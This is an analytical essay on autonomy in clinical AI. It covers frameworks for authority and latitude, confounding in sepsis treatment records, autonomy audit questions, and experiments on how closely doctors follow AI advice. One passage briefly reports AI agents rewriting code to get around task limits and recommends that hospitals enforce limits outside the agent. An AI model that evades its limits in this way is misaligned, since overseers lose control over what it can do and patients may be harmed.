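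Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, use "world model" in a different sense. Their Clinical World Model is a conceptual description of care as an interaction between patient, provider and ecosystem, with the ecosystem including equipment, records and institutions. Unlike the learned model for sepsis dosing, it doesn't learn or simulate anything, and they explicitly exclude the question of how agents learn from the clinical world.

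They use this description to derive eight dimensions for stating what a clinical AI system can do. Five describe the clinical situation: the condition, phase of care, setting, task and type of provider. The other three describe the AI's role: whom it serves, which stage of reasoning it takes part in, and how much authority it has. There are three levels of authority. In monitoring, the AI only observes and gives feedback. In augmentation, a human still does the main reasoning. In automation, the AI replaces the human at that stage, and people check its work afterwards.

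Each claimed competency has its own level of authority. In one example, a patient with an irregular heartbeat wears a monitoring patch. Software has automation authority to collect and process the signal, but only augmentation authority to assess how urgent an abnormal rhythm is, because a clinician has to weigh that assessment. The software sends an ambulance only after the clinician confirms.

Multiplying the categories in Safavi-Naini and colleagues' framework gives about 804 million clinical situations and, with 84 ways for AI to take part, about 67 billion combinations, many of which make no clinical sense. They conclude that validation in one combination provides minimal evidence about another. This doesn't follow from the count alone, because performance might carry over easily between similar combinations. They cite an analysis in which fewer than 6% of radiology models kept their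 original performance on outside data, but the average fall in the area under the curve was 8%, which suggests that much of the performance did carry over. The framework offers a careful vocabulary for stating claims about a system, but researchers would still have to test how far evidence transfers.

### Latitude and authority

A pump that follows a fixed dosing table all night with no doctor on the ward has a great deal of authority but almost no latitude, because the table determines each dose. The AI Clinician has far more latitude when used as an adviser, though it has no authority to give a drug. A hospital needs to know both a system's latitude and its authority. Latitude makes errors harder to foresee because nobody specified in advance what the system would do, and authority determines whether an error reaches the patient before anyone can stop it.

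Current terminology for medical agents can hide this distinction. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, find no uniform terminology in the field. They adopt a definition of agent autonomy as functioning with little or no human intervention after deployment. An unattended pump could satisfy this definition. They also describe a profile of agency by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who rates autonomy separately from planning, goal-directedness, efficacy and intentionality. Much of what Russell and Norvig would call autonomy could fall under those other headings.

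A system with latitude in how it reaches a goal can still use it to gain authority it was not given. Ranisch and Salloch mention cases in which AI agents changed their environment to reach a goal, including by rewriting code to get around the limits of a task. The AI Clinician cannot do this, because its only outputs are 25 dose combinations. An agent that can write and run code might, so a hospital would have to enforce the limits outside the agent rather than only state them in its instructions.

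### When the records mislead

A system given wide latitude in what it learns can still learn the wrong thing. Festor and colleagues warn of "confounded causality" in sepsis records. Confounding occurs when a factor affects both the treatment a patient receives and the outcome, so that the treatment appears to cause a difference that is due to the factor. If the records do not contain that factor, the algorithm cannot adjust for it.

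The invented example can illustrate this too. Suppose the doctors gave the vasopressor mainly to patients who looked well to them at the bedside, and nobody recorded how patients looked. Among 1,000 patients, the full picture might be:

| | Given fluid | Given vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Looked well | 80 patients, 86% survived | 160 patients, 82% survived |
| Looked ill | 720 patients, 66% survived | 40 patients, 62% survived |
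| All patients | 800 patients, 68% survived | 200 patients, 78% survived |

Survival is four percentage points lower with the vasopressor in both groups, but the drug appears better overall because most of the patients who received it looked well. The algorithm has only the figures in the bottom row. If the four-point harm is real and doctors followed the algorithm's advice for everyone, survival would fall from 70% to about 67%. A program that copied the doctors would have avoided this harm.

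In real hospitals the bias could be in the opposite direction, making the drug look worse than it is, since doctors often start vasopressors when fluids have failed and the patient is sicker. Retrospective evaluation may not reveal either error, because it relies on the same incomplete records. Data from other hospitals may not help if doctors there respond to the same unrecorded signs. *EHRWorld* claims to model changes in patients as a "fully causal" process, but including the treatment in a model's input does not remove confounding from the records used to train it.

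The developers of the AI Clinician corrected for one kind of confounding by excluding patients whose treatment had been withdrawn, which made the system safer by taking a choice away from the algorithm. Komorowski and colleagues accept that their first model "could have learnt some incorrect decisions" and say that it needs prospective testing. A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the system would help, because unrecorded differences between patients would tend to balance out between the groups.

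### No accepted measure

Assessors can at least record a system's level or profile. There seems to be no accepted measure of latitude for clinical systems, and the obvious candidates have faults.

An assessor could count the policies that people left open to the system, but the count depends on how many states the developers use. Before its developers removed the rare transitions, the AI Clinician could in principle have ended up with any of 25⁷⁵⁰ policies, because it had 25 actions in each of 750 states. Splitting the same patients into 1,500 states would square that number, even if the recommendations hardly changed.

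Another possible measure is how often the system departs from what doctors do, but a high rate doesn't show that the system has worked anything out for itself. In the AI Clinician's test data, patients received close to the recommended dose of vasopressor 58% of the time and close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. A program that picked doses at random would probably disagree with doctors even more often.

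An assessor can list, for each pipeline step, what people specified and what the system learned. The list does not rank systems by autonomy, but it identifies the learned parts, for which a hospital needs evidence of what happens to patients when doctors follow the system's advice.

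## Autonomy as something that belongs to clinicians and patients

Latitude and authority are properties of the machine, but in bioethics autonomy belongs to people. An assessor who takes this view of a sepsis adviser looks at what doctors and patients can still decide for themselves once the hospital uses it. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues have developed a method for assessing machine-learning systems from this view. Their central question is "to what extent is human autonomy vested in the ML solution?" They object to policy debates that call for safeguards for people's autonomy while also describing the software as autonomous.

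They do not regard every transfer of autonomy as a loss. Nobody has time to control every detail of their life, so people hand some decisions to services and devices, and what matters is that they choose when and how. A patient who sets up an app to remind her to take her tablets exercises her autonomy by delegating that task. If her clinic had enrolled her without asking, the app would do the same job, but she would not have chosen it. An assessor therefore can't tell from the software alone how much autonomy a person has lost.

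### Theories of human autonomy

Respect for autonomy is one of the four principles of bioethics, alongside doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. *Respect for Autonomy in the Machine Learning Pipeline* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and colleagues, 2023) cites the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who say that respecting autonomous people means acknowledging their right to hold views, make choices and act on their own values. In a hospital, this principle is most visible when a patient consents to or refuses treatment.

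On a liberal view, a patient is free to make her own choice as long as she harms nobody else. Supporters of relational autonomy, a group of ideas with roots in feminist philosophy, reply that relationships, class, race and gender shape who people are and what they can do. Suppose a woman has a positive result from a retinal screener but can't get time off work to see an eye specialist. On a strict liberal reading her autonomy is intact, because nobody has interfered with her decision. Supporters of the relational view would say her autonomy is limited by her circumstances, which a more accurate screener would not change.

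Subías-Beltrán and colleagues identify three elements of autonomy that matter for decisions. Authority is a person's standing to decide about her own life. Authenticity means that a decision fits who she is and what she values. Agency is the intention behind an action, so a person with agency acts for her own purposes. A patient who signs a consent form because she is too tired to argue has used her authority, but her signature may have little to do with her values or purposes. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues concentrate on agency because decisions are purposeful. This focus is a drawback in medicine because many of the hardest disagreements there are about values.

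### A model of deciding

In their model of how people exercise autonomy, a person has to develop competence well before she makes any particular decision. Competence means the skills that let her decide for herself and let others recognise her as someone who can. To make a decision, she then needs a decision space, enough information to think of options and judge their consequences, and the freedom to choose without being compelled or manipulated.

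A machine-learning system can affect any of these. A junior doctor who always has a sepsis adviser may never become competent to judge fluids by herself. If the adviser doesn't show that a blood result was missing, she is poorly informed. If it shows only one dose, her decision space may shrink to that dose. If her hospital disciplines doctors who depart from the advice, she can't choose freely.

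Subías-Beltrán and colleagues link their model to the "four-abilities model" of the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum, who wrote a guide for health professionals on assessing a patient's capacity to decide. The four abilities are expressing a choice, understanding the facts, appreciating what they mean for oneself, and reasoning. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues match understanding and appreciation to being well informed, and reasoning to forming the decision space. The second match is loose, because a patient may reason well about two options that somebody else selected for her, and a test of her mental capacity would not reveal that a third had been left out. This is a good reason to check the decision space separately.

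### Four areas of vigilance

They identify four "areas of vigilance", or ways a system can damage this process. One of these, the failure to develop competence, is the slowest to appear because it affects people who grow up or train with tools that keep simplifying their surroundings.

Over-reliance means leaving too much to the system, and it can be forced or passive. It is forced if a patient has to use an app to keep her place at a clinic, and passive if she trusts the app too much or is tired of checking it. The two need different remedies, since a warning about the app's errors might help a patient who trusts it too much but would not help one who has no alternative.

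Heteronomy means being governed from outside. ISO/IEC applies the word to machines under external control, but Subías-Beltrán and colleagues apply it to people whose decisions follow the system's outputs instead of their own judgement. Heteronomy in this sense differs from over-reliance because the system also shapes how the person frames the decision. A doctor who double-checks each recommended dose is not over-reliant, but she may still think only about doses because that is what the screen shows.

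Misalignment is a mismatch between the data, the world as it is, and the world as people would like it to be. In criminal justice, for example, developers want to predict reoffending but have data only on rearrest and reconviction, which depend on what the police know. Similarly, a medical model that uses hospital admissions to measure illness would count a sick person who cannot reach a hospital as healthy.

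### From two conditions to fourteen questions

The framework took three papers to develop. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2022), in *The forgotten human autonomy in Machine Learning*, reduced autonomy to two conditions, being well informed and being able to decide freely. They reviewed European policy documents and concluded that none offered an effective way to apply the principle. They also warned that people often mistake a prediction for a decision, although a prediction does not compare options or their consequences. Developers should therefore assume that the person meant to check the system may contribute almost nothing, and should provide another route for people who reject its advice.

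The 2023 paper moved the analysis into the development process, describing the risks to autonomy in design, data, model and use. It already included the idea that data "predefine the decision space", but it had no questions for auditors. The 2025 version added the stage of developing competence, reorganised the process into the four pipeline steps, and attached a question to each of 14 risks. The questions are for developers, because they carry out the design decisions, but auditors can use them too.

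Subías-Beltrán and colleagues wrote the questions for machine learning in general. The table gives each in short form with an illustration from healthcare.

| Step | Question | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| World | Can the system change how users see themselves? | A daily risk score makes a healthy man think of himself as ill |
| World | Does it make default decisions for users, and with what effect? | A dose is already filled in when the doctor opens the order |
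| World | Does it suit all ages and medical conditions among its intended users? | A patient with a tremor can't press the buttons |
| World | Do developers explain its limits in a way people understand? | A patient takes "not detected" to mean that her eyes are healthy |
| Knowledge representation | Do checks on data quality cover representativeness and outside influences? | The records include few patients from one ethnic group |
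| Knowledge representation | Are the possible outcomes rich enough for the decisions users face? | A retinal screener has no output for glaucoma |
| Knowledge representation | Do developers state who the system is for, and the risks for others? | A clinic uses an adult screener on a child |
| Model | Does it give explanations that users can act on or dispute? | The doctor sees a dose but no reason for it |
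| Model | Can people have the system forget them? | A patient withdraws consent after the model has learned from her record |
| Model | Is it optimised mainly for personalisation, at the expense of variety? | An app shows only treatments like those a patient accepted before |
| Model | Have developers identified all third-party components and their limits? | A bought-in program smooths away a faint sign on a scan |
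| Prediction | If use requires specialist knowledge, have developers set out the skills users need? | Untrained staff act on a complex result |
| Prediction | Can it affect privacy, or people's freedom to decide without interference? | A patient avoids a test because her employer might see the result |
| Prediction | Do its inputs depend on earlier models, and how do developers handle feedback? | A sepsis model learns from doctors who followed its own advice |

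Some of these concerns matter less in a clinic than elsewhere. The concern about personalisation comes largely from recommendation systems that keep showing people what they already like, whereas a retinal screener gives every patient one of the same two results. Feedback could matter a great deal for a sepsis adviser. If doctors follow its advice and the hospital then retrains it on their records, the new version would be trained partly on the results of the old version's recommendations, and treatments the old version never recommended would become rarer in the data.

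### What the labels leave out

The question about possible outcomes is the strongest reason to use this framework, because classifying a system by level, profile or billing category means accepting its set of outputs as given. The labels fix that set in advance, and Subías-Beltrán and colleagues warn that users may overlook whatever it leaves out.

IDx-DR has only two possible results, so a patient with mild disease should get the same one as a patient with none. If she knew about the early damage, she might decide to control her blood sugar more tightly, but the result doesn't show it. Her primary care provider can't read the photographs, so he or she doesn't learn of it either. They both see the referral decision, but not which grades of disease the developers merged.

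The makers can reasonably argue that the screener only has to decide who needs a specialist, and two results are enough for that. A longer list would require the software to separate neighbouring grades accurately and clinic staff to explain them. Whether the set is "rich enough" depends on which decisions count as relevant, and Subías-Beltrán and colleagues leave that to the person answering. A developer thinking only of referral could therefore call the set rich enough when a patient might not.

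The AI Clinician's omissions are more serious. It can recommend only fluids and vasopressors, and it learned nothing from patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. When a patient is dying, the system can recommend a dose but can't suggest that the doctor talk to the family about comfort care. Any intensive-care doctor knows this option exists, but a new recommendation every four hours might keep her attention on dosing and delay the conversation. This is plausible, but Subías-Beltrán and colleagues report no experiment showing that users overlook options missing from an output.

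### Whose autonomy?

Subías-Beltrán and colleagues conclude that the "end-user" must have effective authority over decisions. In much consumer software, the user is also the person affected by the decision, but in a hospital they are usually different people. A doctor uses the sepsis adviser, and the patient, who may be unconscious, receives the drugs. The retinal screener could have three end-users: the operator, the primary care provider and the patient. An auditor's answer to the question about explanations could be yes for the doctor and no for the patient.

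*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, a 2024 essay from the University of Tübingen, distinguishes a doctor's autonomy from a patient's. It argues that a patient may decide by her own values, even against good reasons, because it is her life, but that a doctor has no such right in her professional role. The doctor has discretion because general rules can't cover every patient. This discretion, which the essay calls "purposeful autonomy", is legitimate only as long as it serves the patient's health, well-being and wishes. A doctor may also refuse on grounds of conscience to take part in some procedures, such as abortion, but according to the essay, AI is unlikely to affect that freedom.

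A system may therefore justifiably restrict a doctor. According to the essay, if doctors make better decisions for their patients with a tool than without it, they have no right to ignore the tool, although they may reject a particular recommendation if they have arguments against it. This conflicts with giving the end-user final authority, at least when the end-user is the doctor. If a hospital proves that a dosing system saves lives and then makes the system harder to override, an auditor who treats the doctor as the end-user would record a loss of autonomy. Under the Tübingen argument, the doctor was not entitled to the freedom she lost, provided the system also respects what the patient wants.

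The Tübingen argument seems right about why doctors have discretion. It still leaves them with a good deal, because the essay holds that current AI tools are too limited for doctors to do without their own judgement. It sets three conditions for exercising that judgement:

- The doctor needs enough information to judge whether the output suits this patient. Someone must first have evaluated the tool and its data. She does not always need to know why a recommendation works, since medicine accepts many treatments on the evidence of trials alone, but an explanation can help her to notice that the patient belongs to a group the model handles badly.
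- She needs the competence to combine the output with other knowledge. If the AI Clinician recommends a vasopressor while a guideline favours more fluid, she has to weigh the two and explain the disagreement to the patient or family.
- Her use of the tool must be voluntary, in the sense that she can depart from it when she has good reason. Few people propose forcing doctors to obey software, but fear of a lawsuit could turn recommendations into "quasi-commands". A shortage of staff can have a similar effect by leaving no time for review.

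The voluntariness condition covers something that the 14 questions mostly omit. A developer can answer all of them well and then sell the system to a hospital that allows each doctor 30 seconds per case, a limit that only the hospital is responsible for.

### What physicians say

Evidence on how AI affects doctors' autonomy is limited. In *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser and colleagues (2025) searched two databases for qualitative studies published up to November 2023. Of the 369 they screened, seven qualified, and only one of those focused explicitly on physician autonomy.

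The findings were sorted using a model that divides physician autonomy into seven components. Four are clinical: accepting patients, controlling diagnosis and treatment, controlling how others evaluate care, and controlling other professionals. The other three are social and economic: choosing a specialty and place of work, controlling earnings, and controlling the type and amount of work. No study covered all seven, and none dealt with earnings or accepting patients.

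The results were mixed for most of the themes within these components. In five studies, participants worried that AI would weaken doctors' control over clinical decisions. In four, participants thought it might strengthen that control, especially for less experienced doctors, by confirming their judgement or suggesting possibilities they had not considered. Participants in all seven studies expected AI to save time, but in three, some doubted it because people would have to enter data and correct errors. Participants expressed only fears about legal consequences. Doctors worried about liability for disagreeing with the software and about managers later using it to audit their decisions.

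Whether an effect counts as a gain or a loss can depend on how autonomy is defined. One study counted better adherence to guidelines as a benefit of AI, but Grosser and colleagues point out that, under the seven-part model, strict adherence may reduce a doctor's control over treatment. Under the Tübingen essay's definition, strict adherence would be a loss only if the guideline served the patient worse than the doctor's own judgement.

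These studies mainly record hopes and fears. Only one recruited doctors specifically because they had worked with medical AI, while the others showed participants descriptions or videos of possible systems. Most of the interviews took place before large language models became common, so the doctors' expectations may have changed.

### Values inside a recommendation

A recommendation can be medically sound and still be wrong for a patient who wants something else. The Tübingen essay warns of paternalism if doctors carry out AI recommendations against patients' preferences, and proposes that they use the output in shared decision-making, where the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient her aims. This is difficult if the software's recommendations are already optimized for a particular aim. The AI Clinician's reward of +100 depends only on whether the patient is alive after 90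 days, so survival on permanent dialysis receives the same reward as a full recovery.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. With drug A, 60% of patients are alive after two years, but half of the survivors have permanent numbness in their hands. With drug B, 55% are alive and none have numbness. Let death count as 0, survival without numbness as 1, and survival with numbness as w, a number that depends on the patient. Then:

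- Value of drug A = 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × w
- Value of drug B = 0.55 × 1 = 0.55

Drug B is better for anyone whose w is below about 0.83. A retired teacher who sets w at 0.95 gets 0.585 from drug A and should take it, but a violinist who sets w at 0.7 gets only 0.51 from it and should take drug B. Software that maximises survival recommends drug A to both. More data would not correct the violinist's recommendation, because the predictions are already accurate and the disagreement is about w.

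If the software shows only "drug A", the doctor may not realise that there is a choice to discuss. If it shows the chance of survival and of numbness for each drug, the doctor can ask what numbness would mean to the patient. The same model can be behind both displays, so developers who want to protect the patient's autonomy have to think about how the software presents its results as well as how accurate they are.

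### Whether patients have a say

Patients can only object to a system if they know about it. The interviews that Grosser and colleagues reviewed show some disagreement about whether to tell them. In a study of 14 stroke survivors, 6 relatives and 14 health professionals in Germany and Switzerland, participants thought patients should have a say in the use of AI. In another, of 45 physicians in Singapore and India, many saw no need to discuss it with patients. Small interview studies can't establish how common either opinion is, and these two asked different groups of people in different countries.

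Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, disagrees with the many ethicists who think clinicians must tell patients when they use machine learning, although he accepts that disclosure might sometimes be prudent. He rejects the argument that undisclosed use threatens patients' autonomy and shared decision-making. Another argument for disclosure relies on the view of the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm that patients may refuse any diagnosis or treatment planning that involves machine learning, because people have a right to act on rational concerns about the future of society. Hatherley replies that this right would be far too broad, since it would let patients refuse any healthcare practice they had rational concerns about.

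He also warns that telling patients a system performs poorly for some of them, and asking them to accept the risk, could shift responsibility onto them and excuse those who could have prevented the harm. The hospital should instead fix the system or stop using it.

This objection is strong against disclosure as a substitute for safety, but weaker against disclosure in addition to safety, because a patient may care who makes a decision even when the system is safe. Hatherley also limits his case to decision support, where a clinician is always involved, so it does not cover a screener such as IDx-DR, whose results no specialist has to check. A weaker version of Ploug and Holm's right covers only diagnosis or planning done entirely by machine. A patient could use it to ask for a human reader, but she would have to know that the software was reading her photographs, and the clinic would have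 to offer an alternative.

### Measuring perceived control

Researchers can also ask people how much control they feel they have. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) did this for three versions of a home prototype that recognises medicines, sends reminders and records what a person has taken. Recognition worked the same way in all three. One version recorded a medicine only after the user confirmed it. Another recorded it automatically and let the user undo the entry. The fully automatic version started the recognition itself and recorded the result, with no confirmation and no routine undo.

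Participants tried each version in three situations: taking a medicine on time, responding late to a reminder, and picking up the wrong container. You and Zhou varied the order of the versions and used only placebos or empty containers. They collected 53 questionnaires, but only 32 people completed all three versions, and 27 of those answered every item on the longer scales. The participants were adults with experience of or interest in medication, care or digital health, so not all of them were patients.

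Four statements made up the scale for autonomy. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they could choose which functions to automate, could confirm decisions before the system carried them out, could easily undo or override its actions, and felt in control of the process. The main results were:

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Confirm first | Undo afterwards | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
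| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Dignity and respect | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.34 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |

The fully automatic version scored significantly lower on autonomy than the confirm and undo versions. It interrupted people least, yet only three of the 32 liked it best. The confirm and undo versions did not differ significantly in preference, dignity or satisfaction, so the study does not show that undo is the better design.

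The autonomy scores need some caution because two of the four statements are about confirming and undoing, which is nearly what You and Zhou varied. A version that allows neither ought to score badly on those statements. If those two ratings fell by about 1.7 points each and the other two stayed the same, that would account for the entire 0.87-point gap between the undo and fully automatic versions. The dignity and satisfaction ratings do not have this problem, and they differ in the same direction.

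In interviews with 11 older adults, five preferred the fully automatic version, more than chose either of the others. Some had poor memory or found small screens difficult, so each request to confirm was another task they could get wrong. One valued depending less on relatives to monitor her medicines. A supporter of relational autonomy would recognise this case, since software that takes over a task can make a person more independent of the people around her. The three who preferred to confirm first worried mainly about monitoring and where their data went. Some who liked full automation still wanted to approve changes to a prescription.

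People also disagreed about the same task. Eighteen participants chose routine recording as an action the system could automate fully, and 18 chose it as one that should need confirmation. You and Zhou conclude that users should be able to adjust the settings, which fits these results better than any single level of automation.

The study transferred fairly little control to the software, which kept a record while the person still decided whether to swallow the tablet. Participants used it for only one session, in a research setting with nothing at stake. This kind of questionnaire measures the feeling of control, which can be mistaken. A doctor who can override every dose may report full control even when the advice shapes most of her decisions, so researchers would have to observe her choices as well as ask her about them.

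### No score

The 14 questions do not produce a score, and counting the yes answers would not give a meaningful one, because a yes is good for the question about explaining limits but a reason for concern for the question about default decisions. Most of the questions also have a second part, such as how the developers validated something or what effect they expect, and Subías-Beltrán and colleagues set no standard for an adequate reply, so two hospitals could put the same questions to the same developer and reach opposite conclusions.

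The list of questions was proposed without being tested on a real system, and no clinical validation appears to have been published. It is unknown whether auditors who use the list find problems they would otherwise miss, or whether those problems are the ones that trouble patients. Relying on developers to answer the questions also creates a conflict of interest, because a company has little reason to report that its product weakens its users' judgement.

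Subías-Beltrán and colleagues describe their proposal as diagnostic, meant to help people find where a system may affect autonomy and to give engineers and ethicists a common language. It does not produce a score, which suits that purpose. As with profiles, a single total would hide where the problems are. It would also have to combine the doctor's autonomy with the patient's, and nobody has proposed a defensible way to weigh one against the other.

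The reply justifies using the questions to start a discussion, but they could still fail to identify problems. Researchers could test this by giving the list to several auditors, having each examine the same sepsis adviser, and comparing their findings with problems that doctors, patients and families report after using it. They would need to ask the questions separately for each group. Without such a test, a hospital can use the list to look for problems, but has no basis for claiming that one system respects autonomy more than another.

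## Is advice still only advice when clinicians follow it?

A doctor can disregard software that recommends sepsis treatment, so most schemes rate it as having little autonomy. Festor and colleagues put it at level 1 because a human makes the final decision and bears the responsibility. The FDA exempts some decision support software from device rules if clinicians can review the basis of each recommendation. People who see autonomy as belonging to clinicians and patients object that the right to refuse a recommendation doesn't protect anyone if doctors never use it. If a doctor approves every recommended dose without thinking, the patient gets the same doses as from a pump controlled by the software, so authority over the dose has in practice passed to the software.

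Part of this disagreement is about what it means to decide, which no experiment can settle. The rest is a factual disagreement about how closely clinicians follow the advice and whether they notice when it is wrong. According to a brief from AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, human review depends on people being effective and consistent reviewers, "an assumption that does not always hold true".

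### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that clinicians do not carry out. A hospital can calculate it from records of what the system advised and what the doctor ordered. But these records don't show what the doctor would have ordered without the advice, so the hospital can't tell whether a doctor followed the advice or had already chosen the same treatment.

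To calculate a switch rate, researchers ask the doctor for a decision before she sees the advice. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which she then changes to what the system recommended. It suits yes-or-no choices such as whether to refer a patient, but a doctor can also move a dose part of the way. For doses, researchers can use the weight of advice, a formula that Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, take from earlier work by Yaniv and colleagues:

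weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor intends to give a vasopressor at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the system advises 0.20, and she gives 0.16. The weight is (0.16 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.6, so she moved 60% of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely. This case would count as an override because she did not give 0.20, and it would not count as a switch, so neither the override rate nor the switch rate would reflect the large change in the dose.

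The weight of advice has faults too. It is undefined if the advice matches the doctor's first dose, and unstable if the two are close. A doctor who intends 0.19, sees advice of 0.20 and gives 0.21 has a weight of 2, although the dose hardly changed. Asking doctors for a first dose may also make them more attached to it, so the experiment may understate the influence of the advice. Researchers can avoid this by comparing doctors who see the advice with doctors who do not, but this measures only the average influence.

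### Why high reliance is not in itself an error

A doctor may be justified in often following a system that is correct more often than she is. Whether her reliance is a problem depends on how often she follows correct advice and how often she follows wrong advice.

An invented example shows why these two rates matter. Two doctors each disagree with a screening program on 200 patients. Each patient either needs a referral or does not, so either the doctor or the program is right each time. The program is right for 160 of these patients and wrong for the other 40.

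| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when the program is right | 120 of 160 | 144 of 160 |
| Switches when the program is wrong | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Overall switch rate | 75% | 75% |
| Correct final decisions | 130 of 200 | 178 of 200 |

The doctors follow the program equally often, but only Doctor B can tell good advice from bad. Doctor A switches three-quarters of the time, whether the program is right or wrong. She would have made more correct decisions (160) by always following it, so her review made the results worse. A scale based on who has the final say would rate the two doctors as the same safeguard.

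Real clinics may have doctors like Doctor A. In August 2026, Medical Economics reported on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, which argued that AI alone outperforms doctors working with AI in areas where it is consistently better than doctors alone. In such an area, a doctor who always followed the software would be handing over the decision, on the people-centred view, but her patients might still be better off. A hospital would need evidence that the software is better before encouraging doctors to follow it, and nobody has shown this in a trial for sepsis dosing.

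### Experiments with sepsis advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested how much the AI Clinician's advice changes what doctors prescribe. The researchers asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for 16 written cases each. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI's doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the variables that most influenced those doses.

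When doctors saw the AI's doses, their fluid prescriptions differed from those of unaided doctors by an average of 90 mL an hour, and their vasopressor prescriptions by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Adding the explanation made almost no difference. Seeing other doctors' doses had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant.

On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated their likelihood of using such a tool at only 2.55 and senior doctors at 2.16. Their attitude to AI and their experience had little to do with how closely they followed the system's advice, and doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice. A hospital therefore can't find out how much a system influences its doctors by asking them. But the experiment could not show whether this influence was good or bad, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients,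 and the averages count changes in either direction.

In a 2025 simulation, Festor and colleagues tested whether doctors catch dangerous advice. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors worked alone in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors assessed six patients with sepsis and chose doses, then saw a recommendation for each patient that was said to come from an AI. The researchers had actually written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and high blood pressure. According to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings.

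The doctors then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe advice, but this counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion and assumes that the senior doctor would have refused. At 83%, about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would have gone ahead.

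Doctors changed their own prescriptions after seeing the advice in 46% of trials. The weight of advice, which measures how far doctors moved their prescriptions towards the recommendation, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, although doctors stopped the unsafe ones far more often. A doctor can refuse to let a machine give a dose and still move her own dose towards it, so an assessor who counts only refusals could miss part of the advice's influence.

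Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to its explanations and did not go back to the chart or monitor to investigate. The researcher playing the nurse also challenged each doctor about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior doctors changed their minds and let the dose go ahead.

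The 83% may be higher than a hospital could expect, because the unsafe doses were extreme and so easier to spot, and the doctors had no other patients to attend to. The question about stopping an automatic dose also resembles supervising a system at level 2 more than using advice at level 1.

Sivaraman and colleagues used advice that was harder to judge. They chose six complex cases in which their model tended to do worse than doctors, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated every possible treatment in advance. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose it in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose the same treatment in 8.0%. The increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor, which suggests that physicians chose some poor treatments because the model recommended them.

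Yet physicians who saw the advice chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have reached by always following it. Physicians without advice did so in 47.1%, which was not significantly different from the group with advice. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it often chose slightly more or less fluid or vasopressor than it recommended, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "advice adaptation". These choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further from the advice. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case or reassess it.

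An override rate would count every adapted treatment as a rejection of the advice. The software affected the physicians' decisions, but they did not simply follow its advice, and their own judgement prevented much of the harm that poor advice could have done.

### Planted errors in diagnosis

Automation bias is easier to measure in diagnosis than in dosing, because researchers can use cases with known answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

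| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced errors, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion wrong. These figures do not predict error rates in a clinic, because the researchers supplied the suggestions and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong. Radiologists who used a real product for months might learn to distrust it if it were wrong that often.

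More recent trials have used large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on these models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For one group, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The other group's recommendations had no errors.

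Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger than the average gap.

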